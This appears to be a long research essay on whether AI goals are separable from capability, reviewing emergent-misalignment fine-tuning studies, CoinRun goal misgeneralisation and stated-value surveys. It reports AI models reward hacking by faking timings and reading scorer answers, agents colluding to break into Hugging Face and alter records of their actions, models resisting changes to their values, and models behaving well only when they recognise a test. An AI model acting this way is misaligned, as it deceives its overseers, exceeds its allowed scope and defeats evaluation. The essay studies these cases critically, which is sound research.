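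A persona feature is a combination of numbers spread across the network, a little like the altruist's concern for others when it depended on the difference between two weights. A feature is still more like a dial than a goal slot, because researchers can turn the toxic persona up or down but can't replace it with a wish to count sand. Workshop programmers, by contrast, can put any function in $U$.

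### Good and bad habits move together

Emergent misalignment is surprising because the fine-tuning data concerned only one subject. If each of GPT-4o's aims could vary independently, training it to write insecure code would have changed how it wrote code but not its views on murder. Several attempts to produce only the narrow change suggest that doing so is difficult. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules and found no runs that learned the narrow task equally well while behaving better in general. In *We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment*, Hao and Andrews (2026) mention another study in which general misalignment consistently fit the narrow bad data better than the narrow change did.

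This favours the view that training ties goals together. If *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* is right that language models don't separate knowledge from values, that would help explain why training GPT-4o on incorrect mathematics made it unethical. If knowledge and values were inseparable in a strong sense, though, the models that behaved worse should also have known less. However, Llama-3.3-70B scored only slightly lower on the ability tests.

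Some of the behaviours are also only loosely linked. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates of misaligned answers on Betley's eight questions, and 68% of the pairs differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The largest difference was most often in deception. Gemma-4-31B became considerably more deceptive, while its rates of discrimination and hallucination barely changed. The 0.425 in the table somewhat exaggerates the increase in deception, because the models' deception rates were already 46 to 70% before fine-tuning. A shift of 0.425 would take a model from 60% to 77%.

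The same study gives reason for caution about the original result. Fine-tuning on insecure code made the models more discriminatory, but their average rate on Betley's questions was 0.00 across the eight models, so testing with those questions alone would have missed the change.

Honesty can also change partly independently of other good behaviour. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7% and lowered its score on an honesty test from 56.3 to 46.2%. Steering the fine-tuned model with an honesty direction taken from the original model raised its honesty score to 79.4% with one method and 74.6% with another, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers, respectively, were still misaligned. If one setting controlled both, a model more honest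 than the original should have been at least as well behaved.

Studies of values inside models that nobody had deliberately misaligned have similar results. *Towards Multi-Value Alignment via Value Localization in LLMs* (2026) traced values such as honesty and helpfulness to particular attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between words. Most pairs of values were only weakly correlated, but harmlessness and honesty were quite closely linked in one model. Moral value can also affect unrelated judgements. In *Value Entanglement* (2026), a small model's ratings of economic value correlated at 0.73 with its moral ratings, although the true economic values were almost uncorrelated with people's moral ratings. This is some evidence against separability, since a system with a cleanly separate goal slot should be able to estimate a price without its moral values affecting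 the estimate.

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, go further and deny that fine-tuning gives a model a general evil persona. They used the model's activations before any fine-tuning to measure how far each of 822 test prompts was from the fine-tuning data. The further away a prompt was, the less evil the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average correlation of −0.73. Models that were only instructed to be evil showed no such consistent pattern. Fine-tuning data written as code also produced only about half as much misalignment, on average, as data with the same content written as advice.

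They also tested whether different kinds of bad data change the same thing inside a model. They trained one model on bad medical advice, and 4.48% of its answers were misaligned. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered that rate to 1.30%, but removing the direction from a version trained on insecure code raised it to 15.28%. This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that every kind of bad data changes the contents of a single slot. In GPT-4o, however, the toxic persona became more active in all the misaligned versions that Wang and colleagues examined, including those trained on code. The two groups used different models and ways of finding directions, so both results could be right.

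### A minor positive update

In the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call the original result a positive update, "albeit a minor one". If bad behaviours go together, good ones may too, so training a model to act well in one respect might make it act well in many others. They conclude that relatively weak AIs may be more useful than they had expected, but they don't think this helps much with superintelligence.

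One of their reasons is that the direction inside the model probably represents something that usually accompanies goodness, rather than goodness itself. It might overweight social consensus and underweight uncomfortable truths, for example. They mention the language model Llama 2, which refused on ethical grounds to explain how to gut a fish. A superintelligence that pushed the world as far as possible in such a direction might do terrible things. The Llama 2 example is weak evidence about current models, since it dates from 2023, but the general worry doesn't depend on it. None of the experiments tests what happens when a very capable system pursues one of these directions as hard as it can.

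Their other reason is that a system can have a concept of goodness without being driven by it. The fine-tuning results support this. GPT-4o evidently had the concept throughout, but training on 6,000 programming examples changed how it behaved. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) similarly describes the character traits of language models as "highly fluid".

Optimists can point to the same fluidity. OpenAI concludes that "alignment also generalizes strongly", because a small amount of good data from one subject restored good behaviour in other subjects. It suggests that developers ask what sort of person would excel at a training task and how that person would behave elsewhere. If this works, developers don't have to specify every value separately, since training a model to be a conscientious programmer may also make it a considerate adviser.

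This seems a reasonable hope for present models, but the retraining experiment supports only part of it. GPT-4o had been a helpful assistant before anyone trained it on insecure code, so the 120 examples may only have returned it to a character it already had. They don't show that a narrow set of good examples could create such a character. The recovery was also not quite complete. The model retrained on health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so some of the original bad habit remained after its general behaviour had improved.

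Both sides could accept that good and bad behaviour are bundled. They disagree about whether the bundling would persist in a much more capable system, and whether anything in the bundle would reliably motivate that system. Experiments on today's models can't settle either question, but they make it harder to believe that training picks each of a model's goals independently from the full range of possible goals.

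### What deliberate fine-tuning can't show

Betley and colleagues found that training on data they chose can produce a model that combines considerable ability with malicious answers. This is more than design-space orthogonality requires, since the model exists. But the result doesn't show how common such models are or estimate the training gap, because the 6,000 examples used to fine-tune GPT-4o weren't sampled from the data developers ordinarily use. These experiments also can't show whether misalignment arises without harmful fine-tuning data.

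These experiments can't establish a final goal either. Most of the evidence is short answers to questions, and a model that recommends robbing a bank hasn't planned a robbery. When Wang and colleagues steered a model with the toxic persona, they described its answers as in the style of a comically evil character. A model might play this character for a paragraph without pursuing any goal for long.

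### How to test for separability

A proper test would have to change what a system does over long tasks. Suppose a language model runs the workshop and reliably looks after its patients, and we use fine-tuning or steering to try to make it care about paperclips instead. We would then give it jobs in which the two aims conflict, without telling it which to choose. If it consistently chooses paperclips, even when it meets obstacles, we have changed what it pursues, at least in a behavioural sense.

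Then we'd measure what else had changed. We could test the altered model's skill by comparing it with the original model working under an explicit order to make paperclips. If the original made 1,000 in a week and the altered model makes 950, it has lost very little skill. If it makes only 300, its skill probably depended on its old aims. We would test its value knowledge by asking both models to predict which splints patients will complain about, and reward accurate predictions so that the altered model has a reason to try. We should also check aims we hadn't meant to change, such as honesty towards suppliers.

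The comparison needs a control, because any fine-tuning can damage a model a little. Domingues and colleagues already provide much of what a test of separability needs. They include matched training on good answers, use separate measures of ability and score each behaviour separately. A fuller test would also measure what the model knows about values, include long tasks and repeat the training several times for each change.

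Such an experiment would also need to test a wider range of goals. Human text is full of villains, so a model that easily becomes one may only be switching to a character it already knows. Counting the grains of sand on Boracay would be a harder test, because hardly anyone has written as a person who wants that above all else. If researchers could instil that goal with as little training as villainy takes, and with no loss of skill or knowledge, the model would have something close to a goal slot. If they had to retrain most of the network, the critics would be right about separability, even though the resulting model would still be an intelligent system with a strange goal.

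## What ordinary training has produced

We have to study systems trained in the ordinary way to find out how often models go wrong without anyone intending it. The most useful studies record both what a system has learned about people's wishes and what it then does.

Suppose the workshop's AI keeps tying splints too tightly. It may not know that patients dislike this, which would be a lack of value knowledge. It may know and do it anyway, so its knowledge doesn't govern its actions. Or its behaviour may be incoherent, with some splints tight, some loose, and no aim that explains the difference. Only the second case is direct evidence of a training gap. If the AI doesn't know, teaching it should solve the problem. Incoherent behaviour can also hurt patients, but it isn't the pursuit of a goal.

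### A coin at the end of the level

The classic experiment uses the video game CoinRun. A character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. Then they moved the coin. The agents still ran and jumped skilfully, but they generally went past the coin to the end of the level.

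The paper calls this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a new environment, a system keeps its abilities but uses them to pursue something other than what training rewarded. An agent that got stuck or ran into an enemy would have failed by losing its abilities instead. The reward was not at fault either, since the agents earned it only by getting the coin.

It is hard to tell how thoroughly the agents ignored the coin, because the way to the wall often runs through it. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of test levels, compared with 55.50% for a program that just moved right with random jumps. The trained agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid lava and monsters. Langosco and colleagues compared their agents with one that couldn't see the coin and would hit it only by accident. The agents that could see it missed it less often, so they may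 have been slightly drawn to it, like the toy learner that gave the coin a positive weight but gave more weight to going right.

Incoherence doesn't explain the result. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through it and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall.

The agent was trained using an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. A researcher looking for a goal slot might start with the critic, since it contains the nearest thing to a standard of success. The critic gave its highest values to positions beside the permeable wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference. If those values had governed the actor, it would have stopped at the wall or gone back to it. The actor and the critic had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin, and a researcher who inferred the agent's goal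 from the critic would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

The problem was easy to reduce. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agents went for it far more often in the test, and more variation helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeats the experiment and reports that agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere in the level. Critics of counting arguments can fairly cite these results, because a huge number of odd rules would have fitted the training levels, but the agents learned the intended one.

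Other substitutes were harder to remove. Agents rewarded for reaching a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze kept heading for the corner until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large area. Another agent learned to find a yellow line, then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though nothing in its training had indicated that colour mattered more than shape. In each case the experimenters knew which feature to vary, but developers who want a system to care about people have no complete list of the other things its training happens to reward.

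None of these agents knew anything about people, so they are an extreme case of missing value knowledge. The experiments show that an agent trained on a correct reward can competently pursue the wrong thing, but they did not test whether a system that understood its trainers' wishes would do the same.

### Cheating that a model recognises

We can question a language model, as METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do and how they behave, did with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes automatically scored tasks in programming and AI research. In one of them, o3 had to write a fast program for a calculation. Instead, its program found the answer that the scoring system had already worked out, returned it, and interfered with the timing so that the program seemed almost infinitely fast. This is *reward hacking*,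 getting a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring without doing the work.

METR then asked o3 whether its plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" ten times out of ten. But on some other tasks it reliably answered that its cheating was what the user wanted, so a lack of knowledge about what the user wanted may explain some of the cheating.

The question came after o3 had produced the plan, so o3 may not have considered whether it was cheating until someone asked. But o3 often described its shortcuts openly in the programs it wrote. OpenAI also ran a METR classifier on some of o3's private reasoning, and METR confirmed that the passages the classifier flagged contained reasoning about how to hack the task. That makes it unlikely that o3 did these things by accident, though it could have reasoned about a trick without considering whether the user would mind.

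To test whether o3 was treating the tasks as a game in which finding loopholes was part of the challenge, METR added instructions to one task and ran the model 20 times with each version. Telling o3 to solve the task in the intended way, not to cheat, or not to reward hack made almost no difference, and it still planned to cheat in most runs. When the prompt presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be from about 48% to 86%, but even 48% is high. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that o3 might behave differently if it believed the stakes were real.

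The rate of reward hacking depends heavily on the tasks. METR found it in 0.7% of runs on one large set. On a second set it was more than 43 times as common, or about 30%, and on one task in that set it happened every time. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring program, though the tasks were also harder. These counts may well be too low, since METR's two ways of finding cheats each missed some that the other caught.

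This pattern could mean that o3 has a fixed goal of maximising its score but finds an opportunity to cheat only on some tasks. It would fit equally well with a habit that certain circumstances trigger, as in Carlsmith's messy goal-directedness. A habit seems to better explain o3's behaviour on a programming-contest task, where it often wrote code to read the answers as if they were stored within reach, although no answers were there. METR also points out that o3 receives no reward for its scores on these tests. If METR is right, o3 learned to cheat in training, where cheating earned reward, and kept doing so.

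METR left out one task because it couldn't tell why models broke a rule. The instructions allowed only a small set of operations, and models often used others. They might have learned to break the rule because doing so scores well, or they might have forgotten it, which would be a failure of ability, and the transcript would look much the same in both cases.

METR also had people do the tasks and paid them for good scores. It knew of only one person who had cheated the way o3 did, although a few had started their clocks late, an easier way to cheat that wasn't available to the model.

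The ten answers of "no" are among the clearest known cases of knowledge failing to govern action, but the act in question was fairly harmless. METR describes the cheating as easy to spot and its direct dangers as rather contrived, so o3's behaviour is far smaller in scale than the misalignment that Thorstad thinks the power-seeking argument requires.

According to METR, knowledge didn't help because its tests are more like the tasks on which developers reward a model for high scores than the conversations in which they train it to respect people's intentions. If so, one network could learn to respect those intentions in conversation but disregard them when pursuing a high score. More varied training in following intentions might be enough to fix this, much as a few randomly placed coins were enough in CoinRun. But the CoinRun researchers could always see whether the agent had reached the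 coin. If developers punish a language model whenever a monitor catches it cheating, they may teach it to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

NIST, the US government's standards institute, describes work in which researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic altered common tests so that no honest solution could pass. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. If more capable models also understand people better, then the models that understood people better generally behaved worse. Training independence would then be false for these models, but in the opposite direction from what Belrose and Heylighen expect.

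Some models may count as honest only because they are too weak to find a way to cheat. An experimenter could separate ability from willingness by describing the same cheat to every model and seeing which ones use it. NIST also doesn't analyse whether a model understood that its solution was unwelcome. That is reasonable for deciding whether a test score is valid, but it means the cheating rates can't be used to work out how much of the cheating comes from models not knowing that it was unwelcome.

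### Stated values in 23 models

A model's other values might follow a different pattern from cheating. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) compared the preferences of 18 open and five proprietary models over 500 imaginary outcomes, from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Each question offered two outcomes, and the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question repeatedly and in both orders, then looked for a set of scores for the outcomes that would account for all of a model's answers.

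They treated the value of each outcome as slightly random, with an average $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$. The probability that a model prefers $x$ to $y$ is then

$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. If $x$ has an average of 1, $y$ has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose $x$ about 76% of the time.

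Models with higher scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fitted this formula better. The largest ones almost never had circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. When the researchers instead asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had scored highest more than 60% of the time. This kind of coherence differs from the one in the hot mess paper, which concerned errors on hard tasks, so both results can be right.

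The more capable models also had more similar preferences. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that this comes from overlapping training data. The finding is evidence against the idea that training draws each model's goals at random from the full range, since capable models would then be no more alike than weak ones.

But the values the models share could still differ from ours. To compare how much a model values lives in different countries, the researchers fitted a curve $U(N) = a\ln N + b$ to its scores for saving $N$ lives in each country. Suppose the curve is $\ln N + 2.3$ for one country and $\ln N$ for another. Since $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$, the model values one life in the first country about as much as ten in the second. GPT-4o's answers implied roughly this rate, with one life in Japan worth about ten in the United States. They also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of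 a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences if asked directly.

More capable models were more opposed to outcomes that would give an AI power through physical force, but their liking for other kinds of power stayed about the same. They were also less willing to have their values changed. The researchers tested this by describing futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more capable a model was, the more it tended to dislike the bigger reversals. A single number for how goals vary with capability would therefore average an improvement with a change that many people would consider a deterioration.

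All of this evidence comes from single-letter answers about imaginary events. The models' choices had no consequences for them, and they could not reason before answering, so GPT-4o's ranking of countries might reflect loose associations with the countries' names. Mazeika and colleagues say that the reluctance to change is not evidence that current models actively resist change. MMLU measures knowledge of subjects such as law and chemistry, which is only a rough guide to whether a model knows what people want.

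### Agents with impossible tasks

An accident in July 2026 provided better evidence about action. AI agents taking part in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers examine the agents' actions and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that, by mistake, had no legitimate solution. They worked together on ways to fool the automatic scorer, and the attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to find out how the scorer worked.

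Agents recognised that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks and joined it anyway. They wrote this in their reasoning before acting, which makes it better evidence than o3's answers after the event. The agents were mistaken about the scorer, not about people's wishes. They believed it would check how they had got their answers, but as far as METR understands, it wouldn't have, and a much simpler cheat would have passed.

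Hundreds of agents shared out work over several days, and incoherence can't explain much of that effort. Their goal is less clear. Some agents risked failing their own tasks, or deliberately ended their attempts, to gather information for the others. An agent whose only final goal was to pass its own test would have had no reason to do that. Perhaps these agents wanted the whole group to pass, or perhaps training had given them habits of persistence and cooperation that added up to a common cause that no human or AI had chosen. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out of it.

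In a short summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, adds that although many of the agents tried to alter records of what they had done, they seldom seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to deceive the scorer. The incident is therefore strong evidence that agents can know about values without acting on them, but weak evidence of the long-term scheming that Belrose and Pope consider unlikely.

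Dividing 700 by 1,200 does not give a rate of misalignment. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, so those who joined the attack were a small minority. But agents with solvable tasks had less reason to cheat, and some of the rest may never have found the messages. The agents also influenced one another. Most importantly for training independence, they weren't separately trained systems. Greenblatt attributes most of the activity to one internal OpenAI model and roughly 5% to another, GPT-5.6 Sol, so the 700 agents are much closer to one observation than to 700.

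The investigation had limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and had about 1,300 extremely long transcripts, which they read largely with the help of AI agents they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the researchers' remit did not include what had happened in training. Greenblatt mentions OpenAI's account that agents had been using unapproved message boards during training since May, but the investigators did not check this account. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to particular training runs. Until somebody does this, we can't say whether training rewarded this sort of conduct directly or whether it grew out of something more general.

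METR had reason for concern before the attack. Its *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an earlier study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which concluded that agents working inside these companies "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a minimal rogue deployment, a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This is a judgement about what could happen, and METR doesn't estimate how often it would.

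### What a "low" risk rating covers

Developers also test their own models before release, and the 2026 incidents affected how much they trust the results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 kept the rating at "low".

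Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases that rating on separate claims about the models' goals, what they could do in secret and whether safeguards would stop them, so the rating isn't an estimate of the training gap. A company could rightly call the risk low for a model that often pursued the wrong thing, if the model was bad at hiding it and people could reverse the damage. One of the report's claims about goals is that severe, unnoticed misalignment throughout a model is "very unlikely". Anthropic is less confident about misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, and the report lists the possibility that such cases are more harmful and harder to find than the company expects.

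Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) conducted an outside review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but it redacted nothing, and their conclusions didn't change during its review. A review based only on the report can test whether Anthropic's reasoning is coherent, but not whether the measurements behind it are right.

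Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that those measurements have improved, with the best results of any model so far on an automated audit of thousands of simulated situations. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse or to exceed the limits it had been given. The tests now include longer tasks, impossible tasks and situations based on real incidents, which partly answers the complaint that such tests are artificial.

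Other habits didn't improve with these. Without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in its products, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the system card's comparison, and helped most often with harmless or dual-use security tasks. A model that is more helpful with legitimate requests may be more helpful with everything. The better audit also doesn't show that knowledge brings good values. Anthropic had worked on the problem between releases, so better training may explain the improvement, rather than a better understanding of people. That would support the view that developers can narrow a training gap more than the view that the gap closes by itself.

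OpenAI makes a similar claim for GPT-6 Astra, which it considers better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. Transformer, a publication about AI, objects that Astra is also remarkably good at noticing when it is being evaluated, so it might be behaving well to pass. The effect on a measured rate could be large. Imagine a model that breaks the rules in 10% of cases when it thinks nobody is testing it, never breaks them when it recognises a test, and recognises nine tests in ten. Its rate in testing will be

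$$0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$$

or 1%, a tenth of its rate in real use. This doesn't mean that Astra is such a model. A model that is good all the time could be just as quick to spot a test, and then its awareness would be harmless. Anthropic's risk report names the same problem as one of its limitations.

### The missing measurement

To test training independence properly, researchers would have to train many models independently, measure how well each one predicts what people want, and then measure what it pursues when those wants conflict with something else. None of the studies above does all of this. The CoinRun experiments used several training runs, and the agents behaved consistently across them, but none of the agents had value knowledge. METR measured knowledge and behavior together, but mainly in one model.

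The comparison of 23 models comes closest to the size needed. With 23 independent models, a correlation must exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. But models from one developer share data and methods, and many are versions of the same original. If the 23 are worth only eight independent models, the threshold rises to about 0.71. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2, researchers would need about 190 independent models. Nobody is going to train 190 frontier models for this purpose. Training that many small models would be affordable, but they might understand people too poorly to be informative.

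Small numbers are also a problem for anyone trying to measure the training gap. One of Anthropic's arguments is that experience with its earlier models makes severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the new ones. Suppose ten earlier models all turned out to be sound, and each new model has the same unknown chance $p$ of being unsound. The record becomes implausible, at the 5% level, only if

$$(1-p)^{10} < 0.05$$

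which means that $p$ is above about 26%. A developer with a perfect record over ten models therefore needs other evidence to rule out a failure rate of one in five. Anthropic does have other evidence, including experience with training processes that people had designed adversarially. The record also counts only if the earlier models really were sound, and a developer has to judge that with tests that some models may recognise.

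A more modest study would be possible now. Before giving a model an impossible task, researchers could ask one copy how the user would feel about each available shortcut, then have other copies, which hadn't seen the question, attempt the task many times. If the first copy didn't predict an objection, cheating by the others would suggest missing knowledge. If it correctly predicted an objection and the others repeatedly cheated in the same way, their knowledge wasn't controlling their behavior. If they cheated only occasionally and towards no common end, incoherence would be the better explanation. Researchers could repeat this with every model whose developer allowed it and learn how often each explanation applies.
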